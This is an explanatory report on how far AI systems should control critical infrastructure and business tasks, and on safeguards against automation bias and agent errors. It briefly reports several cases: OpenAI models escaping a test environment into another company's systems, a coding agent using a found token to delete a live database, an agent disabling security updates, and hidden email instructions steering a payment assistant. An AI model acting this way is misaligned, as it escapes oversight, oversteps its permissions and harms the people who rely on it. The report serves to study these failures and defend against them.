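CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely heavily on AI may make errors of omission and lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Operators may also misread the AI's output. The guidance recommends training staff to check that output against other sources, such as a separate vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. This is more useful than telling people to be careful, because operators with a second reading don't have to judge whether the AI's output is plausible.

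It also tells owners to compare an AI system's false alarms with the number of real faults, which matters because faults are rare. Suppose a plant has 200 pumps, four of which will fail next month. An AI system flags 90% of the pumps that will fail and 5% of the healthy ones. On average it flags 3.6 failing pumps and 9.8 healthy ones, so only about 27% of its warnings are right. After a few months, staff will probably start to dismiss the warnings. If the plant then tunes the system to give fewer warnings, it will miss more failures, and staff who have stopped inspecting the pumps it doesn't flag won't catch them.

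The guidance calls for ways to return a process to conventional automation or manual operation, and for thresholds that trigger the switch when the AI performs badly. It also advises owners to add the new ways an AI system can fail, and how to bypass it, to their existing safety procedures. Conventional automation can stand by for years if somebody maintains and tests it. A manual fallback is harder to keep ready because it depends on people who have adjusted the dose themselves recently enough to do it under difficult conditions. At Hwaseong, where 25 people work in teams of four, much would depend on how often those teams practise.

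The guidance holds humans ultimately "responsible for functional safety", which means safety from physical harm. It states that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these environments, and it advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. It is particularly cautious about AI that acts directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Systems like Hwaseong's seem not to fully follow this advice, although K-water may have safeguards that its public descriptions leave out.

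Following these recommendations is voluntary. The guidance lists catching AI errors as a benefit of human involvement but gives no figures on how many errors people catch, and the studies of people supervising AI agents give reason to doubt that they catch most of them. Its detailed example, an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, is fictional. Several companies that sell security products contributed to the guidance, but little in it seems designed to sell anything, since it advises owners to consider first whether an established technology would do the job.

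### What earlier automation taught

Dangerous industries have delegated control to machines before. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines how users, design and organisations each contribute to overtrust in automation in cars, airliners and missile defence.

Tesla's Autopilot steers and brakes, but requires the driver to keep watching the road. Shortly before the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, wrote that he had missed exits while using it because he was absorbed in emails and calls, even though his position meant he should have known that it needed supervision. The driver who died had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts. US safety investigators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable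 misuse by the driver appeared to play a role.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars and sent them a software update with more prominent alerts and extra checks. Drivers received no training, could skip the written summary, and could ignore some of the new safety features. The regulator opened another investigation four months later. A utility could have much the same problem if its supplier updates the AI in a controller overnight, because operators would be supervising a system that no longer behaves as they remember.

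Pilots get far more training than drivers, but design has still led them into error. Airbus and Boeing differ on whether the pilot can override the computer. Airbus builds in hard limits that stop the pilot from steering the aircraft into a manoeuvre that would break it or make it fall. Boeing's limits are warnings that the pilot can override. Both companies' aircraft are very safe. Kahn and colleagues argue that either approach can work if the company applies it consistently and explains it to its users.

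Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 Max to keep the aircraft stable, but did not tell pilots about it clearly. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Pilots could override the software, but investigators found that the pilots' reactions did not match the ones Boeing had assumed when it assessed the danger. A safety plan that relies on a plant operator to intervene depends on a similar assumption about how people will react, which the plant can test in a drill before an emergency.

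The crash of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus, shows that handing control back to people can fail even when it happens at the right moment. On 1 June 2009, ice on parts of the aircraft caused inconsistent speed readings over the Atlantic. The autopilot switched itself off, roughly as CISA recommends when a system's data becomes unreliable. The crew suddenly had to fly by hand while dealing with many alerts. They put the aircraft into a stall, in which the wings no longer hold it up, and did not recover even though the stall warning was sounding. Automation had made stalls so rare that the crew had little experience of them.

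The organisational case compares two similar US air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both can track and identify aircraft and missiles and, in their most automatic mode, fire unless a person stops them. The Army preferred to run Patriot automatically because an incoming missile leaves very little time to decide, and critics found that the Army's training relied on rote drills. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents, and three people died.

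In some of those incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a human operator confirmed the engagement even though the system had misidentified its target. One researcher later argued that a semi-automatic system with badly trained staff is in practice fully automatic. This applies to the table above. If the operators of a water plant accept every recommended dose, the plant has delegated dosing to the system, regardless of its official procedures. A regulator could learn more from the share of wrong recommendations that operators reject than from the official description of the system.

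The US Navy trained its crews to be sceptical of the Aegis combat system and kept several sailors involved in identifying each aircraft. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* still shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military one. More human control would not have helped, because the mistake was the crew's.

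Kahn and colleagues chose cases that ended in disaster, so the cases can't show how often automation fails or whether people would have done better without it. They note that automation has made flying safer overall. A gunner with seconds to respond is under much more pressure than someone adjusting a chemical dose over an hour. The narrow lesson about confirmation probably carries over best, because it doesn't depend on speed.

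### The case for letting AI act

Some tasks are too fast or too large for people to do well. A grid planner has to allow for billions of possible combinations of weather, demand and generation. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory, quoted in POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, called it "crazy" that operators analyse only a few of them. He expects AI to cut the time needed to study whether a data centre can connect to the grid from months or years to minutes. This is a strong argument for using AI in planning, where engineers have time to check the result by slower methods before construction begins.

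The argument for direct control rests on speed. When heavy rain suddenly makes river water cloudy, the Hwaseong system adjusts without waiting for a person, according to Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*. The Tokyo notes also list preventing human error as an aim, which is plausible because tired operators make mistakes too. But there seem to be no published figures comparing dosing errors before and after the change, and most descriptions of the plant come from K-water or from organisations presenting it as a success.

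Savings are better documented. Google reported cutting cooling energy by up to 40%, though Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures may be a poor guide to what other operators can save. In RAND's model of a bitterly cold week in Europe, using AI to adjust heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. Larger reserves also make a blackout less likely. AI control of wind turbines saved almost nothing.

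RAND also ran thousands of simulations of a power grid and found that as more operators had AI, the performance of the whole grid began to decline. Operators with AI chose from a wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to interpret and respond to these unexpected moves. The simulations can't establish that real grids would behave this way, but they do show why a trial at one utility isn't enough. The trial could record an improvement at that utility while performance worsened at its neighbours.

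The strongest argument for giving AI this control is defence against attackers. According to a Booz Allen Hamilton report cited by HSToday, intruders in 2025 needed less than 30 minutes on average to get into a network and start moving across it, while defenders often take days to detect them. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) expects AI agents to become a "force multiplier" for defenders, but wants people to approve high-impact actions. Its statement followed a test in which OpenAI's models, with their usual safeguards switched off, exploited a previously unknown software flaw to leave their test environment and enter the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

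If an intruder needs 30 minutes and the engineer on call takes 45 to respond, requiring the engineer's approval guarantees that the defence comes too late. In an office, an agent could disconnect a suspicious laptop without approval, and a mistake would mostly inconvenience its owner. At a water plant, the suspicious machine may be controlling the pumps, so disconnecting it over a false alarm could cause the disruption an attacker would want. Automatic defence is therefore easier to justify in a utility's offices, and at the connection between the offices and the plant, than on the equipment itself.

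### Has an AI system caused an outage?

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of a power cut, water failure or similar outage that investigators have traced to an AI system's own decision. The nearest case is probably the disputed disruption at Amazon, where a coding agent rebuilt part of a cloud service. When New York's utility regulator ordered an inquiry in September 2026, an official called "the possibility of a potential failure" a new category of risk (WXXI News, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, 2026). The officials quoted in the article did not point to any past failure.

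A lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety when regulators don't know what to watch. New York's order required electricity, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI within 60 days and to report twice a year after that. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, asked for a similar review in October. He knew that the state's utilities were using AI, but the extent was not public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). New York's order also defines AI broadly enough to cover both a demand forecast and an agent that operates valves, so the number of utilities using AI would be a poor measure of how much control they have given it.

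Utilities may not be able to trace an AI system's part in an outage even if they look for it. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. That is one person's judgement, though CISA also warns that AI decisions can be hard to audit. If an operator accepts a bad recommendation, the investigation will probably record an operator error, much as Amazon blamed an employee. An outage can be traced to an AI system's own decision only where the system acts alone, and few utilities are known to allow that.

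Too few plants let AI run a process for a good record to prove much. Suppose 50 plants had each done so for three years without an outage. At the 95% confidence level, those 150 plant-years would still be compatible with a risk as high as about 2% per plant per year. If 1,000 plants adopted the same system, a 2% risk would mean about 20 outages a year.

Gartner (2026), a consultancy, predicts that an AI system with the wrong settings will shut down national infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Its press release gives no probability and cites no past case. Its example is hypothetical: a model mistakes high demand for instability and cuts off whole regions. The G20 includes 19 countries and two regional unions, so if the prediction runs to the end of 2028, it covers 19 countries for about three years. For such a shutdown to be more likely than not, each country would need a yearly risk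 of about 1.2%, or roughly one shutdown per country every 83 years. A risk that high isn't absurd, but nothing published so far demonstrates it.

Even if the prediction came true, an AI system's decision might not be the cause. Gartner analyst Wam Voster expects something like a flawed update script or a misplaced decimal, which could bring down a conventional controller too. He recommends an override that only authorised operators can use, and a full simulation of the plant for testing changes first. The override would need a working controller or a practised crew ready to take over immediately, because the grid still has to be balanced when the AI is switched off.

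## Which safeguards reduce the risk, and what is the evidence for each?

Some safeguards try to make people check an AI system more carefully, while others limit what the system can do whether or not anyone is checking. Researchers have run many experiments on the first kind, and most found modest gains. Hardly anyone has run a controlled trial of technical limits, but a company can test a limit by attempting the forbidden action and seeing whether the limit blocks it.

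### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

People who have already formed a view can compare it with the AI's answer. "Cognitive forcing" features in an interface make users think before they go on. The best-known test is Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which 199 people looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI offered suggestions with reasons, and it picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. The ordinary designs showed its suggestion at once. In the forcing designs, participants had to decide first and then reconsider, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

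On the questions the AI got wrong, people picked the right ingredient 49% of the time without the AI, 8% when they saw its suggestion at once, and 27% with the forcing designs. Forcing therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so this 19-point gain should have raised overall accuracy by nearly five points, but it rose only from 56% to 57%. Forcing probably led participants to miss a few more of the questions the AI got right.

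People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, and these designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others. A company that lets staff choose their own settings can expect them to switch these designs off.

Later tests are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested forcing on the plans that many AI agents show before they start work. Their 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some about what would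 happen if a step changed, some about both, and some answered neither kind.

The group that examined assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts and the "what if" group accepted the most, but neither differed significantly from the control group, which answered no questions. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues found that the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of judging a draft correctly (odds ratio 0.45). This contradicts the paper's headline recommendation to use the assumptions questions. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful. This evidence is too weak to justify adding such questions to every plan.

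Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation probably works best when people can form an answer on their own. For example, an accounts clerk can work out whether her firm owes a supplier $8,400, but she can't work out whether the 212th command in a software update should run.

### Explanations and training

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, as the citations did for the physicians in Chanda's study. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation. According to *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced over-reliance across five studies with 731 participants only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. "This supplier is owed $8,400" saves the clerk no work, because she still has to search the ledger, but a link to the order and the last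 three payments lets her check the amount in seconds.

Effort affects whether people correct the mistakes they find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. An approval prompt that lets people accept a payment with one click but requires a written reason for refusing it therefore pushes them towards accepting.

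Leaving out part of an explanation makes the user work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this on 264 people finding the shortest route through a network and 210 people correcting text, and found that partial explanations reduced over-reliance. A person can easily check the answers in both tasks, but most of what an agent does is harder to check.

Training has had limited success. In Skitka's simulator, warning people about automation bias reduced only one of the two kinds of error. Flawed advice lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan even though they had taken an AI course, but that trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. The evidence for practice at the underlying task is slightly better, since briefly doing the task by hand helped people spot failures afterwards.

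### Showing the consequence of an action

An approval prompt usually describes only the agent's next step, which may look harmless on its own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor the summary totals only. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see that sending it breaks the user's rule.

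They gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each group of 20 saw a different kind of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| These, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
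| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two prompts contained identical facts, so the difference between them measures the effect of arranging those facts around the consequence. After adjustment, that arrangement lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 points, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the breach depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each prompt.

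The benefit also depends on how rare unsafe requests are. Suppose staff answer 10,000 requests, of which ten are dangerous, and behave as the volunteers did. Compared with the short description, the consequence prompt stops about three more dangerous requests (7.6 instead of 4.5), but it also leads staff to refuse about 580 more legitimate ones and takes about 47 more hours. Half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, so real staff would probably refuse less often and miss more dangerous requests. The consequence prompt makes sense for the few actions that could do serious harm. For the rest, it takes too much time and leads staff to refuse too many legitimate requests.

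Hossain and colleagues also warn that reviewers may come to trust the summary itself. Their volunteers saw only correct summaries, so the study didn't test whether people would notice a wrong one.

### Planted test cases

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite evidence of it in radiologists, airport security staff and drivers. They also list remedies that did not remove the effect: making people wait before they could answer, showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at, and splitting the image into halves. Results for having two people search are mixed. A countdown on an approval button resembles the enforced wait, so there is little reason to expect it to help much.

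Airports artificially raise the number of targets that baggage screeners see. Threat image projection software adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real bag, and a screener who flags it learns at once that it was a test. At many airports, under EU rules, a screener who falls below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before going back to work, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

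Becker and colleagues tested the method in the laboratory. They had 102 students search displays of 12 letters for a T among Ls, and only one display in ten contained a T. Adding 50 test displays followed by feedback, either in one batch or scattered through the session, helped students find more of the real Ts with hardly any more false alarms. In a later experiment students looked for both Ts and Os, and the more often a letter appeared in the tests, the more the tests helped students find it. Eye tracking showed that the tests drew students' eyes towards shapes like the planted ones, without making them inspect more of the display.

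If this carries over to agents, a company that plants only fake requests to delete databases will teach its staff to notice deletions, but they may be no better at noticing a changed bank account. The company would need to plant several kinds of dangerous request, similar to the ones it fears most.

The planted requests must also look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images from one European airport. Of these, 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. Screeners at that airport caught 88% of planted threats on average, but someone who has learned to recognise the fakes can score well without being better at finding real weapons.

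Planted requests would take little of an office's time. A clerk who answers 100 prompts a day could get two planted ones, which would take 40 seconds in total at 20 seconds each. Planting them often would also make sense because programmers were found to stay alert after a visible failure only until their next success. No company seems to have published results from planting requests among its staff's real approvals, so the evidence comes from tasks with letters on a screen and from baggage screening.

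### Does supervising wear the supervisor down?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues, more pessimistically, that supervising an agent destroys the abilities that supervision needs. Supervisors get less practice at the work because the agent does it, and approving a stream of mostly correct steps encourages quick judgement over careful analysis. As their skill and attention fade, they approve more readily. If the developer then trains the agent on those approvals, training will favour output that is easy to approve, such as confident summaries that people can skim, and the next version will be harder to check.

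Bainbridge described the loss of skill in 1983. The training loop is new, and the paper presents it as a risk that nobody has yet measured. It can arise whenever a developer treats a click on "approve" as proof that the work was good, even if nobody wants tired supervisors.

The paper proposes remedies for software makers and employers. Software could have supervisors record their own view first, ask them questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" at high-stakes moments, and present a finished unit of work for review instead of every small step. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks, share long jobs between several people and have staff regularly do some work without AI. They could also keep anyone who gains from an approval from reviewing, and stop rewarding people for volume.

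Another proposal is to track how long people spend on each review. If the time falls while the approval rate stays the same, they are probably paying less attention. The paper concedes that this is workplace surveillance and that employers might use the data to judge staff. People who know they are being timed may also wait before they click.

The best reply is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than new users do, which offers some support. The paper answers that agents take actions, whereas search engines return results for a person to evaluate, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The point about speed is persuasive because once a supervisor has learned one agent's typical errors, the next version may make different ones. But neither side has a study that followed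 the same supervisors of AI agents for a year and measured what they caught.

Most of the paper's remedies are easy enough to try anyway, but all of them use up staff attention, so an organisation should save that attention for the few decisions that need it.

Automated review doesn't tire, and in Anthropic's test with 1,053 people it stopped 89% of the dangerous commands while the people stopped 13.6%. In Hossain and colleagues' tests of two small models under attack, an automatic gate cut the share of runs that ended in an unauthorised action from 43.3% to 5.0% for one and from 48.3% to 5.8% for the other. With the gate, each model completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. Automated reviewers still miss a lot. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested how well eight models could identify agents' decisions that programmers later objected to, and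 none scored above 0.52 out of 1. People rarely catch what automated reviewers miss. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that its automated monitors flag each week. A company that drops its other safeguards because of the 89% result would be overtrusting automated review.

### Limits on what an agent can reach

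Least privilege reduces the damage from an agent's mistake, a hidden instruction or a stolen credential, because nobody can use a permission the agent doesn't have. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend giving each agent only the resources, operations and time its task needs, and preventing it from changing its own privileges. Least privilege can't stop an agent from misusing a permission it needs, so an assistant that pays invoices can still pay the wrong one.

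Limiting an agent's access requires someone to work out what each task needs, and work is interrupted when they grant too little. The guidance suggests starting with little access and widening it in stages, so that people can learn what the agent needs from each refused request. The evidence for this safeguard consists of reasoning and accidents. At PocketOS, for example, the request that caused the damage should have failed if the agent had used one of Railway's narrower tokens, limited to the test environment.

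A separate identity gives each agent its own account and keys instead of an employee's. Aaron Rose of Check Point told ITPro that an agent needs its own permissions, its own record of normal behaviour and its own audit trail. Separate accounts make least privilege possible, because an agent that logs in as an engineer can do everything the engineer can. After an incident, the company can switch off one agent without stopping the others, and the log shows whether a person or an agent deleted a file. A separate identity does not itself prevent the deletion. A firm with 30 agents also has 30 more accounts to manage, and must close each one when its agent is retired. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend keeping a register of agents and refusing access to any that aren't on it. Nobody seems to have measured the benefit of separate identities.

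Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen or forgotten key works. The guidance recommends replacing permanent keys with ones that expire when the job ends. The PocketOS agent found a long-lived token in a file, and an expired one would not have worked. In the Drift theft, attackers had access to Salesloft's development platform until June 2025 and used customers' tokens in August. Tokens that lasted a day would have expired by then, unless the attackers could renew them.

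An agent can still do harm while its credential is valid, and the harm can be quick, as when PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. A company using this safeguard also needs a service that issues credentials on demand, and if that service fails, every agent stops. The support for this safeguard is again argument and a few incidents.

### Keeping mistakes reversible

Separating test systems from live ones lets an agent make mistakes on copies. Railway allows administrators to restrict the live environment so that other staff can't see its settings or logs, according to Abdelwahab. PocketOS had a separate test environment, and the agent was working in it, but the token it found worked in both. Separation therefore has to cover credentials as well as data. A second system costs money to run and takes effort to keep similar to the live one. If the copy contains real customer records, it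 also gives an intruder another place to steal them from. The evidence for this safeguard is a handful of accidents, some of which happened despite a test system.

An independent backup, which the agent's credentials can't reach, protects against deletion, corruption and ordinary hardware failure, whatever the agent was trying to do. It can't undo a payment or a leak. A company that backs up every night loses half a day's work on average when it has to restore. Storage is cheap, but staff must practise restoring, or they may not know in an emergency that a usable copy exists, as seems to have happened at PocketOS.

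Delayed deletion hides the data at once and destroys it later. Before the PocketOS accident, Railway's 48-hour delay did not cover deletions made through its programming interface, which software and agents use to send it requests. Eleven days before the accident, another customer deleted a volume through that interface. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that the delay now also covers deletions made through the programming interface, and Abdelwahab adds that the company also delays deleting backups. With these changes, PocketOS would have had two days to undo the request that destroyed its database.

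This is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison for any of these limits, though Railway hasn't published how many accidents the delay has prevented. The delay doesn't help when an agent deletes data from inside a database, or when nobody notices a deletion in time. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody checks until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed and the data is gone. The delay should be longer than the longest period in which nobody checks.

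A deletion grace period can cause minor problems for users. *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* describes a customer who couldn't reinstall a program because the deleted volume still counted towards a storage limit, and there was no way to force the deletion. Another customer learned from Railway's automated reply in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026) that nobody, including staff, can shorten the grace period. This is annoying but also useful, because an agent with very wide permissions can't shorten it either.

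### A worked choice for one agent

Consider again the wholesaler with forty employees whose assistant handles invoices. About 200 arrive each month. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise that the people who design or run the system should decide when an action needs human approval, never the agent. They suggest sorting actions by how much harm they could do, how likely that is and whether anyone could reverse it. The wholesaler might sort them like this:

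| Action | Choice | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice mailbox, compare invoices with orders, draft replies | Runs freely | The assistant's own account opens only that mailbox and can read the order records but not edit them |
| Pay up to $2,000 for an unpaid order, to a bank account already on file | Runs freely | Ordinary payment software checks the order and marks it paid, and the bank stops payments above $10,000 a day in total |
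| Pay a larger sum, or an invoice that matches no unpaid order | Needs a person | The bank waits for the clerk's own login |
| Send a message or file outside the firm | Needs a person | The mail system holds it until the clerk releases it |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Impossible | Only the clerk's account can edit them, after she has phoned the supplier |
| Delete invoices, emails or logs | Impossible | The assistant has no such permission, and a nightly copy sits in an account it can't open |
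| Open personnel files or change its own permissions | Impossible | The assistant's account has no access to either |

Suppose that 15 payments and 45 messages a month need the clerk, or about three requests per working day. At three minutes per payment and one per message, they take her an hour and a half a month, while approving all 200 payments would take ten hours.

For each payment, the screen shows the invoice, the order and earlier payments to the same supplier. The clerk records whether the firm owes the money before seeing the assistant's recommendation. Twice a month, the firm plants a fake request, such as a duplicate invoice or an inflated amount, that the bank is set never to pay. Before the assistant starts work, someone logs in with its account and attempts each action the systems should refuse, using dummy records, to confirm that they do.

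The duplicate $8,400 invoice now goes to the clerk because it is too large to be paid without approval and its order is already marked as paid. Her screen shows the first payment next to it. She may still approve the duplicate by mistake, but she is far more likely to notice it there than on a bank statement. If a supplier's email contains hidden instructions to pay a new account, the assistant may try to follow them, but it will fail because it can't add an account to the file.

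Small payments can still go wrong, for example when a supplier bills for goods that never arrived. Under the official guidance, which is stricter than this arrangement, organisations should require approval before any high-impact action. If a firm counted every payment as high-impact, the assistant could prepare payments but never make them, and the clerk would spend about nine more hours a month on approvals.

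Whether those hours are worth paying for depends on the error rate. If the clerk's time costs $25 an hour, a three-minute check costs $1.25. If the average small payment is $800 and the firm never recovers a wrong one, a check that caught every error would save more than it cost if more than one payment in 640 was wrong. If the check caught only half the errors, the break-even rate would be one in 320. The firm can estimate the error rate by comparing a sample of small payments each month with the delivery records, and lower the $2,000 limit if the rate gets too high.

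## Who sets the limits on an AI system's authority, and who answers when it fails?

Whoever deploys an AI agent usually sets the limits on what it may do, as the wholesaler did for its invoice assistant. Governments have published much advice about those limits but few binding rules. Europe's rules on human oversight are the most detailed, but they won't start to apply until December 2027. When an agent fails, it is often legally unsettled who pays, and the blame tends to fall on the employee closest to the mistake.

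### Advice from five governments

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, sorts the risks of agents into five groups.

| Group of risk | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs | The procurement agent that an attacker steers through a minor tool |
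| Design and configuration | The organisation sets the agent up insecurely | An agent that checks its permissions only when it starts |
| Behaviour | The agent reaches its goal in a way nobody intended | An agent told to keep a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | A failure spreads between connected agents and tools | One agent's false output becomes the next agent's fact |
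| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an error | Several agents jointly approve a wrong payment |

The last group is the most relevant to who answers for a failure. In the guidance's example, separate agents plan a payment, look up its details and carry it out, and each makes only a small part of the decision. Their logs are scattered and repetitive. Agents may also start further tasks or create helper agents that the operator never sees, and the same request may lead to a different action the next day. An investigator may therefore be unable to tell which agent, or which choice by its designers, caused the error.

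The agencies tell organisations to write down beforehand who is legally accountable for each agent and who owns the risk. This is sensible, because a company can name a manager even if it can't reconstruct the decision later. But a company's policy binds only its own staff, so it can't oblige the supplier of a faulty tool to compensate anyone.

The agencies' central advice is to avoid giving agents broad access and to keep them to low-risk tasks. They also suggest asking whether a tedious process needs to exist before automating it. Yet they open by stating that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, and they later describe controls for high-stakes actions, such as requiring several agents and a person to agree. They are therefore giving advice for uses they advise against. That is probably realistic, since they can't stop anyone, but a hurried reader could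 take the list of controls as permission.

Nobody faces a penalty for ignoring the guidance, which includes a disclaimer that it is general material and not legal advice. The guidance could still matter after an accident if a court asked what a careful company would have done. Bengio and colleagues report that most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law.

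### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is the main law on the subject. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the Act's rule on human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. The safe state matters at a water plant, where simply switching the system off can be dangerous.

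Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write that, to their knowledge, no earlier EU law explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. They doubt that the Article 14 duty will achieve much as it stands. A provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the organisation using the system decides how many cases each person reviews and what training they get, and affects how tired they are. Article 26 requires these organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the two articles together, so that both parties have to address the bias.

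They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. A notice would probably do little, judging by the reminders to verify in Skitka's simulator. Laux and Ruschemeier reply that the article requires oversight to be *effective*, so a notice that changes nothing should not count as compliance.

A regulator would still have trouble proving a breach. One bad approval doesn't show automation bias, because careful people make mistakes too, and reproducing an organisation's oversight in an experiment would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect cases to depend on expert witnesses, who could check time stamps for signs of inattention. Approving 400 changes at two seconds each would be a fairly clear sign.

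Sometimes people disagree about what the right answer is. In one of their examples, a hiring system selects 30% of female candidates and 40% of male ones. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's fairness threshold of 80%, but an overseer might still conclude that the selection was fair. Agents' actions may be easier to judge, since hardly anyone would dispute that deleting a live database was wrong.

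However, Article 14 probably would not cover most of the agents in this report's accidents. The high-risk category covers certain regulated products and a list of uses that includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The list does not include a general coding agent that deletes a car-rental database or an assistant that pays invoices. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

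Providers of listed systems can also decide for themselves that a system poses no significant risk, for example because it only supports a person's assessment. This exemption is harder to justify where automation bias is strong, because a system meant only to support a decision can determine it if the person always agrees.

### The delay to 2027, and what changed with it

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems a week before they were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review confirms, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators explained that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

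Some of the other changes reduce what the rules will cover. A supplier that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the start date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. A utility could therefore install a controller in 2029 that nobody was required to design for effective oversight. The exemption also gives suppliers a reason to leave old systems unchanged.

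The regulation also narrows the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether an AI system counts as high-risk. It now gives more weight to the provider's stated purpose. A system performs a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and the regulation excludes systems intended solely for efficiency, automation or better performance. The original definition also covered components whose failure would endanger people. A supplier could describe software that sets chemical doses at a water plant as a way to save chemicals, although a wrong dose could make people ill. How much that description matters will depend on how regulators treat such systems.

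Finally, employers must now take measures to help staff who work with AI understand it, but they no longer have to ensure that staff understand it sufficiently. Legislators concluded that the stricter duty was a burden, particularly for smaller companies. Little may be lost in practice, since training has had only modest effects on overtrust.

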